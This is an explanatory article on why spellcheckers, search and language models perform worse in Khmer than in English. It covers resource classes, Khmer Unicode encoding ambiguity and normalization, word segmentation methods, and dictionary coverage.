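# Why language technology that works in English works less well in Khmer and other under-served languages

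## Khmer, English and the idea of a low-resource language

Language technology is software that handles human language, such as spellcheckers, search engines, translation programs and chatbots. It works far better in English and a few dozen other languages than in most of the 7,000 or so that people speak. Khmer, the national language of Cambodia, is one of the languages it serves badly. Khmer has some 19 million first-language speakers, official status and an official dictionary. Even so, *Khmer Spellchecking* (Buoy, Chenda and colleagues, 2025) calls checking Khmer spelling "a challenging, unsolved problem", while English speakers have had usable spellcheckers for decades.

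Researchers usually explain the difference by calling Khmer a low-resource language. Such a language has little digital text, few tools and little labelled data (text to which people have added the answers that a program should learn to give), however many people speak it. English, a high-resource language, has plenty of all three. The label fits Khmer, but some of the problems with Khmer software would remain even if this shortage ended. The spellchecker is a good first example because each of its steps is simple enough to examine separately.

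### How a basic English spellchecker works

The program splits a text into words at the spaces and punctuation marks. It looks up each word in a lexicon, the list of words it accepts as correctly spelled, and flags any word that is not there. For each flagged word, it finds the most similar entries in the lexicon, ranks them, and offers the user the best one or few.

Resemblance usually means edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. *Cat* and *cart* are one edit apart. To find the distance between two longer strings, a program fills in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other. If either part is empty, the distance is the length of the other part, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. In every other case

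D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the i-th letter of one string equals the j-th letter of the other, and 1 if it does not. The three options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. The last cell of the table holds the distance between the whole strings.

Splitting the sentence *We will recieve the parcel on Monday* at the spaces gives seven words, and all of them except *recieve* are in any English lexicon. One substitution turns *recieve* into *relieve*, while *receive* and *believe* each take two. A program that returns the nearest entry will therefore suggest *We will relieve the parcel on Monday*. Some programs count a swap of neighbouring letters as a single edit, which makes *receive* as close as *relieve*.

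A spellchecker's suggestions also depend on its cut-off, the maximum distance at which it considers a candidate. *Khmer Word Search* (Buoy, Taing and Chenda, 2021) notes that a generous limit lets in many irrelevant words, while a strict one may exclude the right word. With a limit of one edit, *receive* would not be suggested.

Better ranking solves the parcel problem. A common approach, the noisy-channel model, treats the typed string t as an intended word w that a slip has distorted, and picks the w that maximises

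P(t | w) × P(w | context).

The first factor is the chance that someone who means w types t, which is high for *receive* because many people reverse the *i* and the *e*. The second is the chance that w appears at that place in the sentence. This comes from a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. The model will give *receive the parcel* a much higher probability than *relieve the parcel*.

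None of these steps involves English grammar, but they depend on four conditions that English happens to meet. First, words have visible boundaries, so the program almost always splits the text correctly. A wrong split would spoil the later steps, because the program looks up whatever strings the splitting produces. Second, each spelling has one stored form. Anyone who types *receive* produces the same sequence of character codes, so the program can compare strings without checking whether two different sequences look alike on the screen. Third, the lexicon is nearly complete, so the program rarely flags a correct word because its list lacks it. English word lists do miss names and new coinages, but a capital letter identifies most of the names. Fourth, there is enough English text to estimate how likely one word is to appear beside another.

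Developers seldom have to state such conditions. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) observes that developers typically describe their systems as language-agnostic, although the few languages they use to train and test them are often related and from the same part of the world.

### Khmer and its script

Khmer belongs to the Austroasiatic family, which also includes Vietnamese. It has 19 million native speakers, and about a million more people use it as a second language. Most speakers live in Cambodia, and others live in eastern and north-eastern Thailand and in the Mekong Delta of Vietnam. According to *Central Khmer*, an entry in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, Khmer is the national language under Article 5 of Cambodia's 1993 constitution and is not endangered. Its difficulties with software are therefore not a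 result of the language dying out.

The Khmer script descends from the Brahmi script of ancient India and is an abugida, a system in which vowels appear as signs attached to consonant letters. A base consonant can have up to two more consonants beneath it, written as subscripts. A vowel sign can stand to the left or right of the base, above it, below it or around it, and other marks may go on top. The base and everything attached to it form a character cluster. The word for "woman", ស្ត្រី, is a single cluster: a base *s*, a subscript *t*, a subscript *r* and a vowel sign. A computer stores the cluster as a string of separate codes, and several orders of those codes can look the same on screen, so Khmer does not meet the condition of one stored form per spelling.

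Khmer spelling also diverges from pronunciation. Consonants fall into two series, and the same vowel sign sounds different depending on the series of the consonant it follows. Khmer also has many loanwords from Pali and Sanskrit, which are often not pronounced as they are written. A writer can therefore know how a word sounds and still badly misspell it. Buoy and colleagues give an example in which the wrong and right spellings are pronounced identically but are six edits apart. A limit of one or two edits is enough to correct *recieve* but would not reach the right spelling here.

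Khmer writers also put no spaces between words. Users could mark the boundaries with invisible spaces, but in an existing document they had to enter each one by hand, as the programmer Puthick Hok explained in 2006 on khspell's project page, *Khmer (Cambodian) Spell Checker*. Hok feared that without an alternative, Khmer would eventually adopt visible spaces, and Cambodians would have changed their language to suit the technology.

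### What counts as low-resource

The most widely used scale of language resources comes from Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft Research India. It sorts 2,485 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled and labelled data each has. They measured unlabelled data, meaning plain text, by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association.

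| Class | Digital resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | virtually no text, no labelled data | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | a small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
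| 4 | very large amounts of text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Vietnamese, Dutch, Korean |
| 5 | plentiful text and labelled data | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

*XTREME-UP* (Ruder, Clark and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark of under-represented languages, lists Khmer in class 1, a class that Joshi and colleagues nicknamed "the Scraping-Bys". Among the national languages of the region, Burmese is also in class 1, Lao in class 2, Thai in class 3 and Vietnamese, a relative of Khmer, in class 4. Resources do not simply follow the number of speakers. Icelandic, with well under half a million speakers, is in class 2, and Estonian, with about a million, is in class 3, although Khmer has more speakers than either.

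Joshi and colleagues make the same point with Dutch and Somali. By their figures, Dutch has less than twice as many native speakers as Somali (29 million against 18 million) but more than 360 times as many Wikipedia articles (2 million against 5,500). The two catalogues list 69 items with Dutch data and two with Somali. Khmer has about as many speakers as Somali and is in the same class.

Languages with more speakers tend to have more resources, but the link is loose. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their presence in text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel data (texts paired with their translations). The rank correlation between score and number of speakers was 0.456. Money accounts for some of the variation. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) found a correlation of 0.56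 between the number of Wikipedia articles in a language and its speakers' share of world economic output. Organised effort also accounts for some of it, and *ABAQUS* attributes the high scores of Basque and Welsh to such effort. A few of the gaps arise from how data is labelled. Malay scores only 24, despite some 250 million speakers on the broadest count, because researchers record most of the relevant data under Indonesian.

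The classes are coarse and becoming dated. When Ranathunga and de Silva added the datasets on Hugging Face, a public repository, 87 languages changed class and 84 of those moved up; Azerbaijani went from class 1 to class 4. They also noticed that Sinhala is in class 0 under that name and in class 1 as "Sinhalese". Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, object that the scheme predates modern language models and that the amount of web text in many languages has changed a great deal since. They instead sort languages by word count in a large filtered web collection: up to 5 million words is extremely low, up to 2 billion low, up to 100 billion medium, and anything beyond that high. The older classes still predict which of two languages will score higher. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared languages from different classes, the one from the higher class had the higher score in 96.2%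 of cases, although the classes explained only 61% of the variation in scores. Khmer's place in class 1 is therefore good evidence that it is far behind English, but it is a poor measure of the size of the gap.

Researchers also disagree on where "low" ends. *Aya Dataset* (2024), which presents a multilingual collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, counts classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, and its companion *Aya Model* (2024) lists Khmer as low-resource. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also includes class 3, so Khmer is low-resource under both definitions. Another convention, which Massoud and Ahmadi trace to work on translation, reserves the term for languages beyond the hundred or so that the main web collections and services such as Google Translate support. Khmer would probably not qualify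 by that standard, because Google Translate supports it. Massoud and Ahmadi found researchers applying "low-resource" or a similar term to 1,073 languages, with anything from a few hundred speakers to over a billion.

Massoud and Ahmadi compared languages' scores on their resource index with test results. For translation, the best single predictor was presence in text collections, with a rank correlation of 0.49 over 807 languages. For reading comprehension, it was parallel data, at 0.69 over 112 languages. These correlations are substantial but leave much of the difference in performance unexplained. They may understate the role of data, since most of the index records only whether a language appears in a source, not how much text it has there.

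### What it means for performance not to transfer

When people say that performance in English does not transfer to Khmer, they can mean three different things.

A method designed for English may rest on assumptions that don't hold in Khmer, as Hok's experience shows. khspell reports that OpenOffice, a free office suite, could already check Khmer spelling if the user supplied a Khmer dictionary and marked the word boundaries. The English procedure worked unchanged once the words were separated, as they are in English. More Khmer text alone would not have helped, because the program split text at spaces and needed an additional step to find the words.

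Sometimes a method suits the language, but there is too little data to train it. Buoy and colleagues wanted their Khmer spellchecker to leave personal names alone, which requires named-entity recognition, the marking of names of people, places and organisations in text. The technique is standard, but they found no Khmer dataset to train it on, so they put English datasets through Google Translate and corrected the output by hand, a shortcut they call "not ideal".

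A model's knowledge may also stay tied to English. Language models learn from text in many languages at once, and developers count on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses in one language what it learned from text in another. Where transfer fails, a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Khmer, because the Khmer question does not bring out knowledge the model already has.

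These explanations can be hard to tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compared how often a model trained jointly on many languages failed to match an English sentence with its translation. The error rate was 7.8% for Arabic and 60.7% for Amharic, although both are Semitic languages. Joshi and colleagues point to grammar, because Amharic has nine features that no well-resourced language in their data shares, while Arabic has none. But Arabic is also in class 5 and Amharic in class 2, so a shortage of data could also explain the difference. Neither explanation fits their other examples neatly. Breton has a higher error rate than Amharic, 83.5%, even though it has only seven of the unusual features. Kabyle has a lower error rate than Amharic, 39.1%, even though it is in a lower class.

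Zamir and colleagues also treat the causes as acting together. They write that the effort needed to bring a language near English performance depends on the amount of text, the language's structure, its writing system and how much it can gain from cross-lingual transfer. Removing one cause at a time can help distinguish them. If a method's assumptions are at fault, marking word boundaries or storing each word in one standard form should help even without new text. If data are short, results should improve as Khmer text and labelled examples accumulate. If knowledge is tied to English, a model should do better on a Khmer question when it is translated into English, provided the translation is sound.

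## From typed characters to words: encoding and word boundaries

An English spellchecker can look up the words in a text file in its lexicon with almost no preparation. Khmer software must first convert the different stored versions of a word into one form and find where each word begins and ends.

### One word, several stored forms

Unicode, the standard that most software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The Khmer word for "to do", ធ្វើ, is a single cluster made up of a base consonant, a subscript consonant, and a vowel sign with one part to the left of the base and one above it. The subscript takes two code points, first U+17D2, which signals that the next consonant goes underneath, and then the consonant itself. *PrahokBART* (Kaing, Dabre and colleagues, 2025), which presents a language model for Khmer, gives three sequences of code points that all display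 as this word.

| What the typist enters | What the computer stores |
|---|---|
| base, subscript, vowel (the usual order) | U+1792 U+17D2 U+179C U+17BE |
| base, vowel, subscript | U+1792 U+17BE U+17D2 U+179C |
| base, subscript, vowel as two separate signs | U+1792 U+17D2 U+179C U+17C1 U+17B8 |

A program that compares code points treats these as three different words. Either typing the vowel before the subscript or splitting the vowel in two puts the word two edits away from the usual form. A spellchecker with a limit of one edit would flag the word but could not suggest the usual form. With a higher limit, it would offer a correction that looks exactly like what the user typed.

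*Khmer Encoding Structure* (Hosken, 2025), a technical note on how computers should store the script, points out that users must type subscripts, vowels and signs in the right order even though nothing on the screen shows a mistake. Simple keyboards pass on the characters in the order the user types them, and fonts draw many different orders identically.

The word for "woman", ស្ត្រី, has 12 possible encodings, because its two subscripts and its vowel can come in six orders and the subscript *t* looks the same as the subscript *d* in modern Khmer. Hosken lists Google's page counts for all 12. The most common encoding, with 8.95 million pages, has the subscripts in the wrong order, while the correct one has 4.95 million. If a search engine matched code points exactly, a user who typed the word correctly would reach about 29% of the total, and one who made the most common mistake would reach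 53%. Other words cause much less trouble. For the word "Khmer", the correct encoding accounts for almost 99% of the page count.

Buoy and colleagues saw the same effect in their *Khmer Word Search* experiment, which used a database of about 10,000 news articles. They searched for the Khmer word for "woman" using three different character sequences. One returned 252 articles and the other two returned none. After they put the characters in each query into the same standard order as those in the articles, all three returned 252.

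Khmer text also contains many invisible characters. Writers and web developers put zero-width spaces (U+200B) between words, mainly so that browsers can break lines there. Other invisible characters change the shape of a cluster. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), for example, can keep a sign above a consonant when the font would otherwise move it below. The same word may therefore occur with and without invisible characters, even within one collection of text.

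### Rewriting text in one standard form

Unicode already has a normalization procedure, which makes an *é* stored as one character equal to an *e* followed by an accent. It does almost nothing for Khmer. No Khmer character has an equivalent of this kind, and Unicode's rules forbid changing the sorting values that it gave the characters when it first added them. Hosken therefore proposes separate rules, on the principle that each correct visual form should have exactly one encoding. A cluster in modern Khmer has this order, in which only the base is obligatory:

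base → robat → subscripts (up to two) → consonant shifter → vowel → modifying signs (up to two) → final sign

The robat is a mark that represents *r*. A consonant shifter moves a consonant from one of the two series to the other. If a base consonant has two subscripts and one is *r*, the *r* goes second in the character order. Subscript *r* appears to the left of the base, so readers often cannot tell whether the typist entered it before or after the other subscript.

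Hosken's program sorts each cluster into this order and then replaces some sequences. It turns the two halves of a split vowel into the single code point for that vowel, and a subscript *d* into a subscript *t*. When a vowel sign takes up the space above a consonant, the consonant shifter usually moves below, where it looks exactly like the vowel *u*. Many people type *u* instead, so the program replaces it with the shifter that the cluster's consonants require.

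For the Khmer word meaning "to do", sorting changes U+1792 U+17BE U+17D2 U+179C by moving the subscript (U+17D2 U+179C) ahead of the vowel (U+17BE). Where the vowel is typed in two parts, the program replaces U+17C1 U+17B8 with U+17BE. All three versions end up as U+1792 U+17D2 U+179C U+17BE.

Normalization does not correct spelling, so some variants remain. The word for "eat" has six encodings in Hosken's list, and the correct one accounts for 44% of the page count. Normalization would raise that share to 91%. Nearly all of the remainder comes from people who typed the wrong shifter of the two. Merging the subscripts *t* and *d* also makes it harder for a program to read text aloud, because it must then determine which of the two sounds the writer meant.

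The note is not a binding standard. Hosken alone is responsible for its contents, and the Unicode Consortium published it without endorsing it. Microsoft's text-display software and the Unicode Standard describe the Khmer cluster differently. Until keyboards and fonts enforce a single order, every program that reads Khmer has to normalize the text itself.

Kaing and colleagues do so with a 2022 version of the same rules, after first deleting 29 kinds of invisible character. The deletion has to come first because the rules work on unbroken clusters. Suppose a typist enters the vowel of "to do" too early and a zero-width space slips in after it, giving U+1792 U+17BE U+200B U+17D2 U+179C. Hosken's program treats the zero-width space as the end of the cluster, so it never sorts the vowel and the subscript together. Deleting the space afterwards would leave a word that looks right but still has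 its characters in the wrong order.

Deleting every invisible character goes further than Hosken's rules, which give the zero-width non-joiner a function in certain clusters. Kaing and colleagues consider such cases rare enough to handle with a dictionary or special rules. Their approach is reasonable for text used only to train a model. There is more reason to keep the character when a program writes corrections back into someone's document, because deleting it can change how a word looks.

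To see how much each step matters, Kaing and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is to predict. If a language model gives the N characters of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Kaing and colleagues used a simple model that predicts each character from the four before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely characters.

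| Text | Original | Invisible characters removed | Encodings normalized as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.08 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 5.51 | 5.14 | 5.12 |
| Asian Language Treebank (translated sentences) | 4.30 | 4.18 | 4.16 |
| LR-Sum (articles with summaries) | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.45 |

On the web crawl, removing invisible characters accounts for 0.21 of the total drop of 0.23. The comparison slightly favours that step, because the model no longer has to predict the deleted characters. Even so, invisible characters clearly disturb prediction more than ambiguous encodings do. LR-Sum barely changes, as Kaing and colleagues expected for text from a single source with consistent habits.

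However, an average over all characters is a poor measure of the effect on word lookup. Normalizing the encodings also removed about 20,000 distinct entries from the web crawl's vocabulary and about 2,000 from the Wikipedia text's. Occasional variants do little harm to a language model, but a spellchecker would flag each one as an error, and a search engine that compares code points would miss the pages that contain them.

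### Finding words with a dictionary

Khmer writers put spaces between phrases or sentences, roughly where English might have a comma, but they follow no fixed rules. A program has to find the other word boundaries itself. The oldest approach uses a word list. *Khmer Word Segmentation and Out-of-Vocabulary Words Detection* (Van and Kameyama, 2013) describes a version called longest matching, using a list of 32,000 words from an official spelling dictionary. The program starts at the first character and looks for the longest listed word that begins there. It cuts that word off and starts again at the next character. If no listed word fits, it cuts off a single character and moves on.

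If the lexicon lists ដែល ("that"), មាន ("have") and បំណង ("intention"), the program finds each word in turn and correctly divides the phrase ដែលមានបំណង ("that has the intention").

A word missing from the dictionary breaks the procedure. In *Khmer Word Segmentation Using Conditional Random Fields*, Chea, Thu and colleagues (2015) ran a dictionary method on a phrase that begins រឿងអាមេរិខេន, "story American". Their word list contained រឿង ("story") but not the word for "American". The program separated រឿង correctly, then matched a short entry, អាម, at the start of the next word. The vowel sign that follows cannot begin a word, so the program split it off by itself. It did the same with the next two characters before reaching another entry, ខេន, which left the word for "American" in five pieces.

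Van and Kameyama call this kind of over-splitting the most common problem in Khmer segmentation. In their examples, the program splits "Obama" into three parts and "supermarket" into two. The reverse error, joining words that belong apart, is less common. The string អ្នកស្តាប់ can be one word meaning "listener" or two words meaning "you listen". Chea and colleagues show that, depending on the choice, a sentence can be about wanting a listener to understand a problem or about wanting "you" to listen in order to understand it. A program that always prefers the longest dictionary entry will choose "listener" whichever meaning is intended.

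Some developers run the matching from both ends of the sentence and compare the results. In *Bi-directional Maximal Matching Algorithm to Segment Khmer Words in Sentence*, Makara, Peng and colleagues did this with a list of nearly 95,000 words. On 19 test sentences, the forward and backward methods each made 70 errors and the combined method made 64. The test is too small to estimate the size of the improvement with much confidence, and matching in both directions still cannot recognize words that are missing from the list.

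### Learning where words end

The alternative is to learn boundaries from text that people have already divided into words. Chea and colleagues used a conditional random field, a statistical model that assigns a label to every item in a sequence. Here the items are characters, and the label says whether a word ends after the character. For a string of characters x and a sequence of labels y, their model has the form

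P(y | x) = exp( Σ_t Σ_k λ_k f_k(y_t, x, t) ) / Z(x).

Each feature f_k is 1 if a condition holds at position t and 0 otherwise. One feature might be 1 when the label is "boundary" and the next character is the subscript sign. Since no word can begin with a subscript, training would give that feature a strongly negative weight λ_k. The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible label sequences add up to 1. Chea and colleagues used features based on the current character and two characters on either side. Such patterns recur in words that were not in the training data, so the model can sometimes find the edges of an unknown word.

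Four annotators took six months to produce the training data. They segmented 5,000 sentences by hand and trained a first model on them. That model then segmented more text, the annotators corrected its output, and the process repeated until they had 97,340 sentences. Normalization needs only rules, but segmentation needs labelled data. Because Khmer is written without spaces between words, its software needs a resource that English software never required.

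Chea and colleagues scored each method on the word boundaries it proposed. Precision is the share of proposed boundaries that are correct, recall is the share of true boundaries that the method finds, and the F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. The conditional random field had an average F-score of 0.985, compared with 0.920 for dictionary matching with the words of the same corpus. It correctly segmented 44% of out-of-vocabulary words, while dictionary matching segmented none of them correctly. For compound words, the rates were 88% for the conditional random field and 57% for dictionary matching.

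These results show a clear advantage, but the scores would probably be lower on unfamiliar text. Chea and colleagues drew the test sentences from the same corpus as the training sentences, and 80% of the test sentences were short travel phrases. History texts, which supplied only 98 of the training sentences, had the lowest F-score, 0.961. Even if only about 1.5% of boundaries are wrong and the errors are independent, about one in seven sentences with ten boundaries will contain a mistake.

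The learned model also makes errors that a dictionary avoids. It split the word for "paragraph" in two because the whole word occurred once in the training data, while its parts occurred 11 and 207 times. Both methods fail on numbers. Khmer forms "six" from "five" and "one", so when a telephone number is written out in words without spaces, the same string can mean the digit 6 or the digits 5 and 1.

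Neural networks can take in more of the sentence. Buoy, Taing and Kor (2021), in *Joint Khmer Word Segmentation and Part-of-Speech Tagging Using Deep Learning*, trained a recurrent network, which reads a text one character at a time and carries information forward. In its simplest form, the network's state after character t is

h_t = g(U h_{t−1} + W x_t),

where x_t represents the character, U and W are tables of learned weights, and g is a fixed function. Their version, called a long short-term memory network, adds gates that control what the state keeps and what it drops. It reads the sentence in both directions, so that each decision can draw on everything before and after the character. For each character it outputs either "no space" or one of 15 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, which also marks a word.

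Segmentation and part-of-speech labelling belong together, because treating អ្នកស្តាប់ as one noun also rules out reading it as a pronoun followed by a verb. Trained on 12,000 sentences, the network performed on a par with the usual method of segmenting first and labelling afterwards. The best of several earlier taggers built on the same dataset had labelled 95.33% of test words correctly, but that figure measures the choice of part of speech and is little guide to accuracy on word boundaries. The dataset's creators had segmented it with the conditional random field tool and corrected some of the output by hand. The network therefore learned to divide text into words largely as that tool does, and its results cannot show that it finds words better.

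### Why people disagree about what a Khmer word is

English spelling conventions settle many doubtful cases, with *airport* written as one word and *bus stop* as two, but Khmer spelling has no such convention. The Khmer term for "airplane" combines "ship" and "fly", and the term for "bus" combines "car" and "city". An annotator can defend treating each term as one word, because the whole has its own meaning, or as two, because both parts are ordinary words.

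Written guidelines differ on when to treat a combination of words as a single word. Van and Kameyama count a combination as a compound if it creates a new meaning. Chea and colleagues also include words that always occur side by side, so their annotators join "now" and "this" into one word for "now". Longer expressions are even harder to classify. The Khmer for "washing machine" is literally "machine wash clothes", which has the same structure as a sentence with a subject, verb and object. Buoy, Taing and Kor conclude that "word" is not a natural concept in languages written without separators.

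Chea and colleagues tried to limit the problem by marking boundaries inside compounds differently from boundaries between words, so that a program could use longer or shorter units as needed. The model was less reliable with these finer distinctions. Its F-score was 0.909 for compounds and 0.887 for suffixes, compared with 0.985 for word boundaries in general.

A segmentation score therefore measures agreement with one team's rules, so scores from different teams are hard to compare. The PAN Localization project in Cambodia reported an F-score of almost 92% for its Khmer segmenter. When Van and Kameyama later used that segmenter as a baseline on their own test, it scored about 75%. The texts differed, and the two teams may also have defined words differently.

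### What segmentation adds to a language model

Better word boundaries made a large difference to the translation systems of the 2010s, which worked by matching words and phrases. Chea and colleagues trained such systems on 155,121 travel sentences and scored them with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. For Khmer to English, dividing the Khmer into syllables gave 49.07. Matching against a published Khmer dictionary gave only 32.35, so poor word boundaries were worse than not trying to find words. Matching against a dictionary made from their own corpus gave 51.82, and the conditional random field gave 59.51. Across ten translation directions, the conditional random field scored 1.1 to 7.7 points higher than the best dictionary method.

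Kaing and colleagues studied the same question with a neural model, PrahokBART, which learns from Khmer and English text and has up to 211 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Like other language models, it processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Kaing and colleagues trained one version on text that a segmenter had first divided into words, and another on unsegmented text.

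| Task | Measure | Without segmentation | With segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Khmer translation | ChrF | 53.01 | 53.54 |
| Khmer to English translation | ChrF | 52.93 | 53.26 |
| Summarization | Rouge-L | 18.07 | 26.23 |
| Headline writing | Rouge-L | 20.49 | 22.92 |

ChrF compares short runs of characters with those in a reference text, and Rouge-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Segmentation raised the summarization score by 45% and the headline score by 12%. It produced a small gain in translation into Khmer and no statistically significant gain in translation into English. For summarization, segmentation outweighed a large difference in data, since a segmented model trained on about a tenth of the text scored 22.81.

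Kaing and colleagues attribute the benefit of segmentation to better tokens. Without it, the program that forms tokens joins strings that often occur together, even across word boundaries. It fused "have" with the first part of "pressure", and "of" with the title "Mr". A model then has to learn "have" again in each combination. This account explains why segmentation helps, but not why it helps summarization so much more than translation.

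Part of the difference may come from the measures. ChrF includes partial matches within a word, while Rouge-L is based on whole words, so a one-point gain means something different on each scale. But headline writing is also scored with Rouge-L, and it improved far less than summarization. The tasks themselves may also matter. In translation, the source sentence largely fixes what the output should say, which may help the model recover from awkward tokens, whereas a summarization model has to select what to keep from a whole article. Text length does not explain the summarization gain, because segmentation produces more tokens, so less of a long article fits within the model's limit.

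The jump in Rouge-L is also weak evidence of better understanding. In the sample article that Kaing and colleagues examined, no model's summary matched the meaning of the reference, and PrahokBART copied the article's second sentence. But the result does show that changing how text is prepared can raise a score substantially without any new Khmer text, as one would expect if some of the gap comes from assumptions based on English.

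It is not yet known whether large general models need word segmentation. Developers of multilingual systems often leave it out so that one procedure can serve every language. A model with far more parameters and Khmer text than PrahokBART might learn from context which tokens belong together. The small gains in translation are consistent with that idea, but the summarization result is a reason not to assume it. A fair test would be to train the same large model twice, once with segmentation and once without. Adding word boundaries to a finished model's prompts would not settle the question, because text in that form would have been rare in its training data.

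Software that works with individual words needs text explicitly divided into words and cannot rely on a language model to handle this internally. According to Makara and colleagues, Microsoft Word could not count Khmer words correctly, and the 2025 Khmer spellchecker has a segmenter of its own. *Khmer Semantic Search Engine (KSE)* (2024) describes segmenting most documents automatically but the important ones by hand.

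## What a Khmer dictionary covers and what it misses

A basic spellchecker flags correct out-of-vocabulary words exactly as it flags mistakes. How often this happens depends on the lexicon's coverage.

### Two measures of coverage

Coverage can mean the share of distinct words that a lexicon lists, counting each word once, or the share of running text, counting every occurrence. The sentence *The cat saw the dog and the axolotl* has eight words of running text but only six distinct words, because *the* occurs three times. A lexicon that lacks only *axolotl* covers 83% of the distinct words and 88% of the running text. For a text of N words, let T be the set of distinct words in it, V the lexicon, and n(w) the number of times the word w occurs. Then

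coverage of distinct words = |T ∩ V| / |T|

coverage of running text = (1/N) × Σ n(w), adding up over the words w that are in both T and V.

Coverage of running text determines how many false alarms a user sees. It is usually higher than coverage of the vocabulary, because a few common words make up most of any text. Under Zipf's law, a rough rule, the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/r. In an imaginary language of a million words that followed the rule exactly, the 20,000 most common words would be 2% of the vocabulary but 73% of running text. Doubling the list to 40,000 words would raise coverage of running text to 78%. Each further doubling would also add about five points, so editors have to find more and more rare words for the same gain.

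The vocabulary also keeps growing as a text gets longer. The number of distinct words in a text of N words is roughly K × N^β, where K and β are constants and β is less than 1. If β is 0.5, a text four times as long has twice as many distinct words. The growth slows but continues, because writers borrow and coin words, mention new people and places, and combine old words into new ones.

In *Which Units for Acoustic and Language Modeling for Khmer Automatic Speech Recognition?* (2008), Seng, Sam and colleagues compared 15.5 million words from five Khmer news sites with a list of 18,000 words from the official dictionary of the time. The list lacked 15% of the words in the text. They attributed a considerable part of that figure to segmentation errors. Their segmenter used longest matching, which could overcount missing words by breaking an unknown name into several fragments, or undercount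 them by dividing a new compound into two listed words.

### The dictionaries and word lists in use

That official dictionary is named after Chuon Nath, the monk who led the work on it from 1926. Rost recounts in *Dictionary, revis(it)ed* that it first appeared between 1938 and 1943 and reached its fifth and last edition in 1967. The 1967 edition has 17,664 headwords, according to Tovnah's *Khmer Dictionary*, a website for searching several dictionaries.

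The Royal Academy of Cambodia's 2022 dictionary, which came out in print in September 2023, is more than twice as long. According to EAC News' *Latest Version of Khmer Dictionary Launched in Print and Digital*, a committee of 65 worked on it for five years and added terms from law, administration and science. The dictionary has 44,697 words derived from 31,073 roots, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Classic Khmer dictionary gets modern update*. Someone has extracted the entries into a data file, *RAC Khmer Dictionary 2022*, but offers it only for research, not commercial use.

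Lack of money has limited the official word lists. The Cambodia Daily's *First Khmer Dictionary Published in Six Decades* describes a 2005 spelling dictionary that had 41,000 words and did not try to include slang. Meach Pon, who worked on it, said it could probably have had 60,000 with enough money to collect more examples of usage. The National Council of Khmer Language, which compiled the 2022 dictionary, told The Phnom Penh Post that limited staff and funds affect how fast it can form new words.

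Volunteers built the main free word list, which is used in the *Khmer Spelling Checker* (2009) from the Society for Better Books in Cambodia (SBBIC). The checker is an add-on for the OpenOffice and LibreOffice office suites, and there is also a version for the Firefox browser. The list merges the Chuon Nath dictionary, Robert Headley's Khmer–English dictionary and two earlier spelling lists. It also includes personal names, dates and number patterns, which were added so that the checker no longer flags Khmer numerals as mistakes. The list had 76,882 words in 2012 and 76,895 in the October 2015 version. In 2022 a user of the LibreOffice version asked for newer dictionary words and more everyday phrases.

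| Lexicon | Date | Size | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuon Nath dictionary, fifth edition | 1967 | 18,947 entries under 17,664 headwords | Tovnah |
| Headley's Khmer–English dictionary | 1997 | 23,967 headwords and 33,543 sub-entries | Tovnah |
| Official spelling dictionary | 2005 | 41,000 words | The Cambodia Daily |
| Royal Academy dictionary | 2022 | 44,697 words | The Phnom Penh Post |
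| SBBIC merged list | 2015 | 76,895 words | SBBIC |

These sizes are only roughly comparable because the compilers count headwords, compounds and phrases differently. The larger modern lists should miss less than the 15% that Seng and colleagues found, but their length alone does not show how much less.

### Compounds, joined words and names

Khmer writers form compounds freely. The prefix អ្នក ("person") turns a verb into a word for the person who does it, so ផឹក ("drink") becomes អ្នកផឹក ("alcoholic"). Buoy and colleagues point out that the prefix can go before any verb of action, and that the official dictionary does not list all the results. Other compounds pose the same problem, such as ភាពរីកចម្រើន ("prosperity"), which begins with a word for "state". Born, May and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Importance of Homophones Spelling Correction Model for Khmer Authors* that the Chuon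 Nath dictionary has only keywords, although people use new combinations every day. Many English compounds, by contrast, contain a space, so an English spell checker looks up *wine* and *drinker* separately and does not need an entry for *wine drinker*.

A lookup can also fail when the dictionary contains every word the user wrote. The official dictionary lists មើល ("look") and ឃើញ ("see") as separate words, but a segmenter may treat មើលឃើញ as one. The program then finds no entry for the joined form and flags two correct words. *THA* (2026), which presents a tool for converting Khmer numbers between words and digits, mentions a segmenter that leaves វិនាទីមួយ ("one second") in one piece. Looking that up would fail in a lexicon that lists "second" and "one" only as separate entries. Adding joined forms to the dictionary is a clumsy remedy, since each new segmenter may join different pairs.

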